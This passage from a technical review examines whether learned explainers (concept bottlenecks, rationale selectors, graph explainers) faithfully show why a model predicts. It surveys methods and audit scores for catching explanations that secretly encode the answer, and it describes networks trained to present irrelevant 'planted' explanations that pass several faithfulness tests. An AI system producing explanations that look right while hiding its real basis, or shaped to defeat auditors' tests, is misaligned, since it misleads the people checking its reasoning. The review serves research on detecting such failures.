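They also prove when a network must learn the intended concepts. The theorem assumes that the image determines the true concepts, that these determine the label, and that spreading probability across concepts that lead to different labels does not improve predictions. Under these assumptions, if no deterministic shortcut fits the training data, every model that fits the data as well as possible learns the intended concepts and rule, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the concepts. Such shortcuts are absent when the task is to predict the sum of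 two digits, but not when it is to predict whether the sum is odd. The results below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Task | Labels | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck without concept labels | Sum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Bottleneck without concept labels | Odd or even | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| SENN | Sum | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| SENN | Odd or even | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
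| Logic-based model with the correct rule built in | Odd or even | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |

On the odd-or-even task, the SENN's labels are almost all correct, but its concepts match the digits only about half the time, and its rule does about as well as guessing when given the true digits. Label accuracy alone would not reveal either problem to a user. SENN doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, so only the experiment supports this result.

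A bottleneck that learns a shortcut can fail on new inputs. Bortolotti and colleagues trained one on every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. One shortcut that fits the training pairs subtracts the second digit's parity from the first's, but it gives the wrong answer for every missing pair. The label score fell from 0.99 on familiar combinations to 0.01 on the missing ones. Labelling every concept in training raised the score on missing combinations only to 0.40. Also training the predictor on true concepts paired with the correct labels raised it to 0.97.

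Less demanding remedies mostly failed. Training the network to reconstruct the images or spread its predictions across more concepts did not make its concepts match the true digits any better. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, kept it from merging different digits but did not otherwise make the concepts correct.

### Making the opaque part smaller

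Some designs leave less room for hidden computation in the first place. *CoxSE* (2024), a paper on survival analysis, compares SENN with neural additive models, which use a separate small network for each input and add up the results:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In an additive model, each contribution depends on one input, so a user can plot it as a curve and check it by eye. If the scanner mark were an input, its effect would have to appear in its own term, and it could not reverse the weight of joint space narrowing. The restriction also rules out legitimate interactions, such as making a chest X-ray matter more when troponin is normal. SENN allows such interactions because every input helps to set every weight, but this also lets the scanner mark change the weight of joint space narrowing.

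Azzolin and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise for graphs, a dual-channel network that adds a readable channel to an ordinary self-explainable graph network. The new channel sums the features of all the nodes and applies a linear rule to the totals. A small network then combines the two channels' outputs, and joint training determines how much each contributes.

On the red-and-blue task, the learned weights amounted to a rule that anyone can check: there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones. SMGNN's explanations for the same task mostly failed the sufficiency test described earlier. The researchers also switched off each channel in turn in the SMGNN with the extra channel, a check that needs no learned explainer. Accuracy stayed at 99% without the subgraph channel and fell to 50% without the rule.

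| Task | SMGNN alone | With rule channel | Channel in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More red or blue nodes | 99% | 100% | Rule |
| At least two red nodes and a ring | 95% | 100% | Both |
| Which of three shapes is present | 93% | 93% | Subgraph |
| Compounds active against HIV (F1) | 97% | 99% | Rule, in nine of ten runs |
| Sentiment of film sentences | 86% | 87% | Rule |
| Molecules that may cause mutations | 79% | 80% | Subgraph |
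| Molecules that can enter the brain (AUC) | 66% | 65% | Subgraph, in nine of ten runs |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 92% | 93% | Subgraph |

The readable channel barely reduces accuracy on familiar data, but its scope is limited. A sum of node features contains no information about how the nodes connect, so on five of these eight tasks the network kept using the opaque channel, and everything said about hard and soft masks still applies there.

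Results on unfamiliar graphs were mixed. When the researchers changed how the red-and-blue graphs were connected, SMGNN on its own fell to 85% while the dual-channel version stayed at 100%. On the three-shapes task, the extra channel raised accuracy from 65% to 82% under one change of background and lowered it from 62% to 43% under another. Azzolin and colleagues attributed this to the general instability of networks not trained for such changes.

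### Which premise this weakens

The architectural reply disputes premise 1, that the explainer is a high-capacity learned function. It succeeds where the explanation is the whole computation, as with the red-and-blue rule. Elsewhere it succeeds only for the last step. A SENN's sum and a bottleneck's linear layer are easy to follow, but the networks that produce their weights and concepts are still high-capacity learned functions.

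Bortolotti and colleagues' theorem also offers an exception to premise 2, since on some tasks a model that fits the data perfectly must have the intended concepts. But to identify such a task, a developer has to know the true concepts and how they determine the label, which is realistic for adding two digits but much less so for grading a knee X-ray.

Architecture can still change what the auditor has to find out. If the model has a hard bottleneck and a short rule from findings to grade, the auditor can see how the findings led to the grade without a second explainer. The auditor still has to find out whether the network reports a bone spur because it detected one or because it detected a scanner mark that usually accompanies bone spurs. Radiologists, to whom premise 4 does not apply, can check the reported findings against new X-rays, ideally from a different scanner.

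## Training the explainer and predictor apart

One can also reply to the regress argument by accepting that the explainer is a learned function but attributing the problem to co-adaptation. If training kept the predictor from learning to read the selector's choices as a code, the selector could reach a low loss only by selecting real evidence. A low loss would then be a sign of a faithful explanation, so Premise 2 would be false.

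Some researchers keep joint training but add a third network to discourage coded signals between the explainer and the predictor. Others train the two separately, or have the model predict before it explains.

### A third player that reads the rest of the text

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues build their comprehensiveness requirement into the training itself. They add a complement predictor, a network that receives only the words the selector left out and tries to predict the label from them. Let L_kept be the predictor's loss on the kept words and L_rest the complement predictor's loss on the others. Each predictor adjusts its weights to lower its own loss, while the selector minimises

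L_kept + λ₁ × max(0, L_kept − L_rest + h) + λ₂ × max(0, words kept − s) + λ₃ × max(0, switches − t)

A switch is a point where the mask changes from keeping words to hiding them, or back, so the last two terms favour masks that keep a few unbroken phrases. Developers choose the limits s and t and the margin h. The λ₁ term is zero only when the loss on the left-out words exceeds the loss on the kept words by at least h. The selector is therefore trained to lower the predictor's loss and raise the complement predictor's loss.

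The table shows how the λ₁ term treats three kinds of explanation when the two classes are equally common, losses are in bits, and h is 0.5.

| What the selector keeps | L_kept | L_rest | Penalty before λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last word, as a code | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every word that bears on the label | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The relevant coin, without the coin that makes it relevant | 0.47 | 1 | 0 |

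The one-word code leaves nearly the whole review to the complement predictor, so it incurs a penalty. On the negative beer review that begins "really cloudy", a joint model without the third player kept ". looks", "no" and "no". The full model kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", which describe what was wrong with the beer.

Yu and colleagues prove that a selector meeting all three of their requirements (sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness) is a global optimum of this loss. Every term is then at its minimum, with the penalties at zero and the prediction loss equal to the uncertainty that remains after reading the full text.

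The theorem assumes that such a selector exists, but if a review repeats its verdict in ten places and the limit allows five words, no selector can meet the requirements. Training may also miss the optimum. The selector learns by trial and error from a reward, and the researchers replaced the two prediction losses in that reward with accuracy to keep training stable. Even at the optimum, the three requirements don't rule out encoding, because the coin explanation in the last row meets them all.

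### An attacker that looks for false signs

Liu and colleagues use their attacker, the second selector that picks words to make the predictor give a wrong class, as a remedy as well as a test. With n classes, each training round has two parts:

- The attacker picks words from a text and adjusts its weights so that the predictor outputs a randomly chosen wrong class.
- The selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor has an extra loss that pushes its output towards 1/n for every class when it receives the attacker's words.

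For example, when the attacker picks full stops from negative reviews, the extra loss trains the predictor to treat full stops as meaningless. Picking them then no longer helps the selector, so the feedback loop ends.

The attacker may also pick real praise from a negative review. Suppose the word "delicious" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, the selector picks it only from the positive ones, and the attacker picks it from the negative ones. The predictor's target is 1 for half of these picks and 0.5 for the other half, so its output settles at the average, 0.75. Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor's confidence in a genuinely positive word will be at least 0.75 if the word is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

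The predicted class is therefore still right, but the example also shows a gap in the remedy. A word equally common in both classes is no evidence by itself. The predictor is 75% confident only because the selector encodes the class by picking the word from positive reviews alone.

With about 10% of each text selected, the attacker improved the match with human-marked words on all three beer and all three hotel tasks. The gains ranged from 3 to 14 points on the 100-point scale, with the largest on hotel service, from 33.5 to 47.1. These are gains in plausibility, and each comes from a single training run.

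The attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, which is more direct evidence that the predictor stopped relying on false signs. But the predictor had trained against this attacker, and a stronger one might still succeed. Liu and colleagues' proof that an attacker can always find a false sign assumes the attacker has unlimited capacity.

### A critic that learns from the explanations

Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, give the job of judging explanations to a learned critic. In their image version, one network, the learner, first trains to classify images. It then produces a map for each image that shows how much each pixel mattered. The critic is a second network that tries to name the class from the map alone. The learner goes on training with

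total loss = classification loss + λ × critic's classification loss

so it has to classify well and also produce maps from which the critic can classify.

A simple linear model could identify the digit from 99.9% of the maps from a network trained with the critic, compared with 12.3% of an ordinary network's maps. This could mean that the maps consistently mark each digit's distinctive strokes, or that they contain a code for the digit, such as a bright patch in a different place for each one.

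The chest X-ray results add to the doubt because the linear model predicted the true class from 99.9% of the maps, while the learner classified only 63.4% of test images correctly. The maps may have come from images the learner had trained on, or the method may have used the true label to compute them. Either way, the 99.9% accuracy is not evidence that the maps show how the learner makes its predictions.

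Stammer and colleagues have better evidence from a test that removes pixels and reruns the learner. On the digits, the effect of removing the pixels that the explanations marked as important rose from −1.3 to 16.5, and the effect of removing the others fell from 23.1 to −0.2. The learner therefore came to depend more on the pixels marked in its explanations.

A critic can also make a model worse. In one dataset, each digit has its own colour in training but a random colour in the test. When the researchers added some training images without this link, an ordinary network scored 87.2% on the test, and one trained with a critic scored 46.0%. The map shows which pixels mattered but not whether they mattered for their colour or their position, so the critic could not penalise reliance on colour.

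### Training in sequence

The third networks described so far all train together with the model they are supposed to keep honest. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separate the training instead. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. A support model trains on full texts. Someone then scores how much each word matters to it, for example from its attention weights.
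2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed length.
3. A new classifier trains from scratch on the extracted words alone, and makes the final predictions.

The importance scores do not need to be faithful to the support model, because the user relies on the final classifier, which receives only the selected words. Jain and colleagues call the result faithful by construction.

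The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for the best version of each method. The joint model is the 2016 design from the earlier test of masks.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Joint, 2016 | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
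| Long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC reading questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Separate training loses little accuracy except on the short SST sentences, where the error nearly doubles. It is also more stable. Over five random starting points, the joint model's score on SST ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, while the best FRESH version's score stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

The classifier is trained after the extractor has made its choices, so the classifier adapts to the extractor but not the reverse. This means an explanation can be encoding even when the two parts are trained separately. Suppose the support model has learned the three-coin task and gives the highest score to coin a when c = 1 and to coin b when c = 0. An extractor that keeps one coin will then show the relevant coin and hide c. The classifier trains on these selections and learns to predict with 90%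 confidence, as a jointly trained predictor would.

This may be why the masks from FRESH predicted the model's decisions better than chance in Jacovi and Goldberg's test. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily show why the extractor selected a particular passage or how the classifier uses it.

### A predictor that learns from random masks

FRESH keeps the selector from adapting to the predictor. REAL-X, the method that Jethani and colleagues propose, keeps the predictor from adapting to the selector. The two parts have different objectives:

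predictor: maximise the average of log q(label | randomly masked input)

selector: maximise the average of log q(label | selected input) − λ × (number of features kept)

Here q is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label. A random mask keeps each feature with probability one half, whatever the input. The selector uses the predictor's output to improve its choices, but the predictor never trains on those choices. Developers can train the predictor first or update both parts in turn, and Jethani and colleagues found that the two approaches work about equally well.

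Suppose the selector signals a 7 by keeping only one black pixel in the corner. The random masks used in training keep that pixel as often for other digits as for sevens, so the predictor has not learned to associate it with a 7. The predictor therefore gives 7 a probability little higher than the usual one in ten, and the selector has to show part of the digit to raise it.

BASE-X, the researchers' own jointly trained selector, uses the same optimisation method and type of penalty as REAL-X, so comparing the two mainly tests the effect of joint training.

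| Measure | REAL-X | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy, own predictor | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| MNIST accuracy, independent evaluator | 86.7% | 56.9% |
| Control-flow feature shown (three datasets) | 100%, 100%, 100% | 35.0%, 24.5%, 27.2% |
| Irrelevant features among those shown | 10.7%, 6.3%, 2.6% | 1.3%, 1.6%, 1.1% |
| Radiologists' average rank among four methods | 1.08 | 2.29 |

REAL-X always showed the control-flow feature but also included more irrelevant features. Part of the difference may come from the penalty λ, which the researchers tuned separately for each method. It ended up lower for REAL-X on the artificial data and the digits, and a lower λ allows longer explanations. On the X-rays, λ was the same for both methods. The radiologists' ranking is also valuable because the radiologists don't share any errors that the evaluator and REAL-X's predictor have in common.

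However, REAL-X can fail when the explanation has to be very short. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches. The two patches on the left show a colour, and the two on the right each show a cat or a dog. If the colour is blue, the label is the top animal, and if it is red, the label is the bottom animal. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the animal that determined the label for every image in the dataset, and never the colour. In simulated tasks with the same structure, it omitted the input that determined which other input mattered in at least 80% of cases.

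In the three-coin example, a predictor trained on random masks gives label 1 a probability of 0.7 when it receives only a = 1, and 0.5 when it receives only c. If the selector can show only one coin, it does better by showing the relevant coin than by showing c. The predictor can't infer c from this choice, so it reports 70% confidence rather than 90%. But c still determines which coin the user sees, and the user never learns that.

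Co-adaptation therefore explains the corner-pixel codes, but not every hidden reason. As long as the selector receives the whole input and the explanation has to leave some of it out, the omitted parts can still determine which parts the selector includes.

### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg change the order of the steps instead of the training. In their design, called predict-select-verify, the predictor first decides from the full text. A selector then looks for a highlight that leads the same predictor to the same decision when the rest of the text is hidden, and the system checks that it does. Because the decision comes first, the highlight can't influence it or reduce accuracy.

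The predictor has to handle partial texts, so Jacovi and Goldberg include randomly highlighted texts in its training. They claim only that the highlight supports the decision, not that it contains everything the predictor used. The word "nice" in the long review of a book holder would meet that standard trivially, though they consider it unlikely to be useful.

To make highlights more informative, the researchers let the user ask why the model chose one class rather than another. In one example, the model classified a news story headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit" as science and technology, when the correct category was business. When they hid the headline, the model changed its answer to business. Restoring "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to change it back. The researchers can find such words by trying the possibilities one by one, so this version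 needs no learned selector.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that Trojan explanations and dominant selectors are impossible in this design because the selector can't influence the decision. But a user can still draw the wrong conclusion. In their example of the film about Iran, suppose the predictor classifies the full review as negative because of the word "Iran", but would also classify "disappointed" as negative by itself. A highlight of "disappointed" passes the check and correctly shows that this word would have been enough, but a user may take it to be the reason for the decision.

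### Scores that should expose encoding

If training can't guarantee honest explanations, developers could instead score several explainers and keep the best. The score then has to favour explanations that don't encode. Puli and colleagues define two standards for this:

- A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can achieve the highest possible score.
- A score strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

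Weak detection is enough for a developer who can reach the best possible score. A limit on length may make that score impossible to reach, in which case the developer needs strong detection to compare the remaining explainers.

ROAR (remove and retrain) uses the explanation to choose which part of each input to hide, then trains a new model on the result. Jethani and colleagues object that a model retrained on the selected inputs can learn the selector's code, as the original predictor did. Puli and colleagues analyse a version in which the new model receives only the inputs that the explanation left out. The explanation scores well if this model predicts badly. They also analyse a score they call FRESH, which deletes the selected inputs instead of masking them. This score differs from the FRESH training method, in which the classifier predicts from the selected words.

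Neither score detects encoding even weakly. In the three-coin task, the two coins that the encoding explanation leaves out carry no information about the label, so that explanation gets the highest mark on both scores.

EVAL-X is the independent evaluator that Jethani and colleagues used on the digits and X-rays. It trains on random masks, like the predictor in REAL-X, and the score is the average log-probability that it gives to the correct label. Applied to the coins with natural logarithms, the score of the encoding explanation is

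0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

The evaluator assigns probability 0.7 to the label that matches the visible coin, and that label is correct 90% of the time. An explanation that always shows c scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, the same as guessing.

| Coins shown | Encoding? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant coin and c | No | −0.33 |
| The relevant coin only | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
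| Always c | No | −0.69 |

The highest-scoring explanation in this example is honest, and Puli and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so EVAL-X is a weak detector of encoding. It isn't a strong detector, because the encoding explanation scores higher than two honest ones. If the explainer can show only one coin, the encoding explanation scores highest.

STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' own score, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

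STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average of I(y; E_v | values shown))

As in their definition of encoding, y is the answer and E_v records whether the explainer made selection v. I is mutual information, so the penalty measures how much more the selection tells us about the answer once the values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode.

For the relevant coin alone, the mutual information is about 0.10 (in natural-log units). Puli and colleagues set α to 20 in their experiments, which would lower the encoding explanation's score from −0.44 to about −2.5, far below the −0.69 of the explanation that always shows c. A small α would not be enough, because with α = 1 the encoding explanation would still score higher, at about −0.54.

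They prove that, for any encoding explanation and any honest one, a large enough α ranks the honest one higher. The required α depends on how strongly the explanation encodes. When the inputs can take only finitely many values, there are finitely many possible explainers, so one large enough α works for all of them. With continuous inputs, an explainer can encode arbitrarily little, so a fixed α may be too small for the mildest cases.

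The four-patch images give a test on real photographs. Higher is better for all three scores, although ROAR has the opposite sign from the other two.

| Patches shown | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom-right patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that the colour points to | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
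| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks both honest explanations above both encoding ones. If the estimates are accurate, an honest explanation can't score below −0.69 on this task, so a developer can also flag a single explainer whose score falls below that value.

### What the evaluator has to get right

Computing each of these scores requires estimating probabilities, usually with another neural network. ROAR needs a model of the label given the inputs that one explainer leaves out. EVAL-X needs the probability of the label given any subset of inputs that an explainer might show, and a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets. STRIPE-X also needs the probability that the explainer would make a given selection. Puli and colleagues train a classifier to predict this from the values shown, sometimes with the label and sometimes with a blank in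 its place. If the label improves the prediction, the selection carries information about the label.

If the evaluator's estimates are bad, EVAL-X can favor a bad explanation. Puli and colleagues describe a task with four inputs, where the label is 1 if exactly one of the two middle inputs is 1, and the outer two are noise. Suppose a faulty evaluator outputs 1 whenever it receives only the first input, and 0 whenever it receives only the fourth. An explainer that shows the first input when the label is 1 and the fourth when the label is 0 then gets a perfect EVAL-X score, although it shows only noise.

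Using a learned evaluator to audit a learned explainer appears to repeat the regress, but premise 2 has much less force here. Premise 1 is true of the evaluator, because it is a high-capacity network. But the evaluator's only task is to predict labels from partial inputs, and its loss measures exactly that. An auditor can check it on new examples with known labels, without another explainer.

That check measures the evaluator's average performance on random masks, but the explainer may produce atypical ones, such as L2X's single pixels. Puli and colleagues reduce this problem by training their evaluator on masks drawn from the selections the explainers can make, still without regard to the input. The opposite danger arises when developers train an explainer against the evaluator, because the explainer may then learn to produce masks on which the evaluator is wrong.

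The remaining assumption is that the evaluator is accurate on the explainer's selections. This is narrower than assuming that the explainer is faithful, and an auditor can test it directly. For a selection such as "only the bottom-right patch", the auditor can hide the rest of every test image, including those for which the explainer chose something else, and train a separate model on the result. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X performed similarly to such models. An accurate evaluator also can't, on average, predict better from part of an input than from all of it. Puli and colleagues mention an experiment on retinal images in which short explanations scored higher than the full image, which they attribute to bad estimates.

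A learned evaluator therefore doesn't have to restart the regress, but it measures only whether the displayed inputs predict a chosen target. In EVAL-X, that target is the label. An auditor can use the model's own output instead, and the score then shows whether the displayed inputs predict what the model does. Even then, an input may predict the model's grade only because it usually accompanies the input the model used, as with the bone spurs and the scanner mark.

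## Testing the explainer by intervention

An auditor can test an explainer without understanding it or using a second learned explainer. The test is to change something, run the network again and check whether the answer changes. On the knee task, the auditor could paint over a bone spur in the X-ray, or leave the X-ray alone and overwrite the bone-spur score.

The two experiments test different parts of the network. If R = q(x) is the explanation for input x and g(R) is the prediction, then

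changing the input compares g(q(x′)) with g(q(x));

changing the explanation compares g(R′) with g(R).

Overwriting the score reruns only the predictor, so it shows whether the predictor uses the explanation. Painting over the spur reruns the explainer as well, so it can also show what the explanation depends on.

### Editing the explanation

If overwriting the bone-spur score never changes the grade, the grade doesn't depend on that score. This happens in a network whose findings are only a side branch. An edit that does change the answer proves less, because it shows that the classifier uses the explanation but the classifier may use it only as a code. For example, if an auditor swaps the green and violet nodes that a degenerate graph network displays in the red-and-blue task, the prediction flips every time, but those nodes only encode a comparison that the explanation doesn't show.

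Concept names can be just as uninformative. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) studied bottlenecks in which developers supply a list of concept names and a pretrained model scores how well each name fits each image. They replaced the usual names with random strings such as "yeoxs", and with terms from an article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". The bottlenecks still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class task.

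This worked because both steps in these bottlenecks are linear. If z is the list of numbers that describes the image, A turns it into concept scores and B turns the scores into classes, then

prediction = B(Az) = (BA)z.

Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so training can produce much the same classifier whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues describe this as bypassing the concepts, but the scores still contain the information. Overwriting the score for "jurisprudentes" would generally shift the prediction, so an editing test would indicate that the network uses this concept. When the researchers added a non-linear step before the scores, accuracy with irrelevant concepts fell by about 25 points but stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing.

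Editing is more informative when someone knows the correct value. If the predictor uses each score as a measure of the named finding, entering true values should improve its answers, as it did when Koh and colleagues entered the radiologists' values. This test can't be run on a green node, because it has no correct value.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a control. The main edit raises the score of every concept that the labels mark as present in the image. The control raises the same number of scores but shuffles which label goes with which score. If only the correctly matched edit helps, the gain depends on what the concepts mean. The same paper describes a network that classified an image as a barbershop because of a high score for "a sign that says barbershop", although the image showed no such sign. Setting the score to zero corrected the answer. That edit shows how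 the predictor used the score, but not why the explainer scored the sign highly.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

Researchers often use corrections to look for leakage, the extra information that concept scores carry. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that a human edit inserts exactly the intended information, so it erases anything else the predictor was relying on, and accuracy may fall. Parisini and colleagues found that their leakage scores strongly predict how models behave under such edits. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes it as a sign of low leakage when accuracy rises steadily as more groups of concepts are set to their true values.

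Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that corrections are harder to interpret than this. They define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction.

A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse. Verghese and colleagues prove a theorem about bottlenecks with an extra channel of unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless: the extra channel carries whatever the concepts leave out, and the information about each named concept stays in its own score. The theorem shows that the harm has no upper bound, even when a model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first.

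Suppose that one unnamed number always equals the bone-spur score during training, so the predictor only sees cases where both are 0 or both are 1. A radiologist then corrects the spur score from 1 to 0, while the unnamed number stays at 1. The predictor was never trained on this combination, so its output could be anything.

A correction can also do harm when nothing leaks. Suppose the grade is the sum of two scores, and the network mistakes a knee with a spur and no narrowing for one with narrowing and no spur.

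| State of the explanation | Bone spur | Narrowing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spur corrected | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both corrected | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct grade is 1. The network's two mistakes cancel out, so correcting only one of them produces a wrong grade. Yet the displayed scores determine the grade in every row, as the user would expect. A drop in accuracy after a partial correction therefore does not prove that the explanation was unfaithful.

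Partial corrections are also the realistic case, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and no doctor will check them all. Verghese and colleagues found that corrections did more harm when the concept labels were less complete. Training a model to predict well from fully corrected concepts reduced the harm when all were corrected, but didn't reliably prevent it when only some were. When they also penalised any rise in loss as corrections accumulated, the harm from partial corrections fell substantially and accuracy held up.

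### What a concept score responds to

Editing a score tests only the predictor. To test the explainer, an auditor can change the image and observe the score. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, do this by relying on many concepts having a location. Covering a bird's tail should change the score for tail colour, but covering another part should not. The table gives the average change in a concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

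| Model and images | Covering the concept's own region | Covering an unrelated region |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Standard bottleneck, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On the bird photographs, which part the researchers covered made little difference. In one example, the network kept predicting the tail colour after the tail was covered, which Raman and colleagues attribute to inference from the head and body. The predictor may well use the tail-colour score to identify the species, so an editing test would reveal no problem. But a user would take "red tail" for an observation when it is a guess based on the rest of the bird.

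Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, covered parts of a hummingbird in a photograph. The scores of several concepts that depend on those parts rose, and two of the four displayed concepts became wrong, but the predicted species stayed correct. This is only one image, but it suggests that the scores carried information about the species beyond the concepts they were named after.

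The verdict can depend on how the auditor changes the image. Raman and colleagues also made simple pictures with a square or a triangle at each of several positions, chosen so that no shape helped predict another. A seven-layer bottleneck predicted the shapes perfectly. Covering a shape changed its own score by 0.50 on average, and covering a different shape changed it by only 0.05, so the network seemed to rely on the right part of the picture. But when the researchers searched for the most disruptive change to the rest of the picture, the score moved by 1.00, its entire range.

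### Sufficiency and necessity tests

If the explanation is a piece of the input, such as a few words or part of a graph, an auditor can test it by deleting parts of the input. The explanation is sufficient if changing the rest of the input doesn't change the prediction, and necessary if removing the explanation does. Researchers have developed several versions of both tests for graph networks, and these versions differ mainly in the changes they allow.

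Necessity tests have the same weakness as editing. Removing the green node from the red-and-blue graph removes the code the classifier relies on, so the prediction changes and the explanation passes. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity tests are unsuitable for finding degenerate explanations, because the classifier responds to the displayed nodes even when they have little or nothing to do with the real decision.

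Requiring an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary doesn't always help. Suppose the network displays the green node, its code for "at least as many red nodes as blue", and an auditor deletes everything else. The remaining graph has no red or blue nodes, which is a tie, so the answer stays the same and the green node counts as sufficient. It also counts as necessary, because the classifier needs it to produce an answer.

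### A benchmark of planted explanations

Researchers had usually validated faithfulness tests by checking whether they favoured explanations that people consider correct, or whether scores worsened as explanations were made more random. Neither method shows whether a test can detect an explanation known to be unfaithful. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained graph networks of three designs to answer correctly while presenting irrelevant parts of the graph as their explanations, such as green and violet nodes, background patches or punctuation. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, and in some cases it rose.

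These networks serve as a reference case because the displayed parts could not have supported the correct answers, so a good test should reject nearly all of the explanations. A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if the prediction differs on any of the altered graphs. A necessity test rejects one if the prediction stays the same after a change to the explanation. The researchers allowed up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. The ranges below cover the three designs, and higher values are better.

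| Test | What it changes | Red and blue nodes | Digit graphs | Molecules | Film sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Deletes everything outside the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| RFid− | Deletes random connections outside it | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Suf | Replaces the rest with the rest of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Fid+ | Deletes the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
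| EST | Deletes random nodes and connections outside it | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

RFid− fails on the red-and-blue graphs because it removes only connections, and the answer depends on the number of nodes of each colour. Suf fails because it replaces everything outside the explanation with the same part of another graph from the same class. Suppose that other graph has 60 red nodes and 40 blue ones, and its explanation is also a green node. The replacement then includes all 100 red and blue nodes, so red still outnumbers blue and the prediction stays the same.

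Suf also rejects good explanations. As a check, the researchers trained networks to display everything relevant, which meant all the red nodes in a graph with more red nodes than blue. Suppose such a graph has 10 red nodes, and the swap combines them with the rest of the 60–40 graph. That rest is only 40 blue nodes, because the graph's 60 red nodes are its explanation. Blue nodes now outnumber red ones 40 to 10, so the prediction flips and Suf rejects the explanation. Suf rejected 76–93% of the good explanations on this task and 0–3% of the planted ones, nearly the reverse of what an auditor needs. On the digit graphs, it rejected 35–86% of the good explanations, so its 99% rejection rate for the planted ones there is less impressive than it looks.

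### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The last row of the table is the researchers' own proposal, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which also produced the rejection rates for ordinary training given earlier. For a graph G with explanation R, it is

EST(R, G) = the largest d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G,

where f is the whole network and d measures how far apart two predictions are. The altered graph G′ contains the explanation plus any selection of the other nodes and connections. Taking the largest difference, instead of an average, prevents many harmless changes from hiding one that matters.

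EST can distinguish between networks that give identical explanations. A network could display a single edge under either of the two rules discussed earlier, "the graph has at least one edge" and "every node has at least one edge". Under the first rule, the explanation passes because adding other parts of the graph back never changes the answer. It fails under the second because adding a node without its edges changes the answer.

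Nobody can try every selection of the other nodes, because 100 nodes have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. The researchers tried 50 random selections, each keeping about half of the other nodes. This sampling explains why half of the planted explanations survived on the red-and-blue task. If a graph has 48 red nodes and 52 blue ones, a random half reverses or ties the count in about 38% of tries, so 50 tries will almost certainly find a change. With 20 red and 60 blue, a random half changes the result less than once in 200,000 tries.

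More tries help, but slowly. With up to 1,000 tries for one of the designs, the rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the other tests gained nothing or levelled off at around 17%. But an auditor who suspected that the network was counting colours could delete all the blue nodes, and a graph with more blue than red would change class at the first attempt.

In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained two networks to display the digit in an image as their explanation while relying on coloured patches that gave away the class. These explanations would look right to a reader. EST rejected 51% and 54% of them, and RFid− rejected none for one network and 16% for the other. But when the researchers swapped the colours for those of another class, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0.1% and 3.4%. They knew to swap the colours because they had added the patches themselves.

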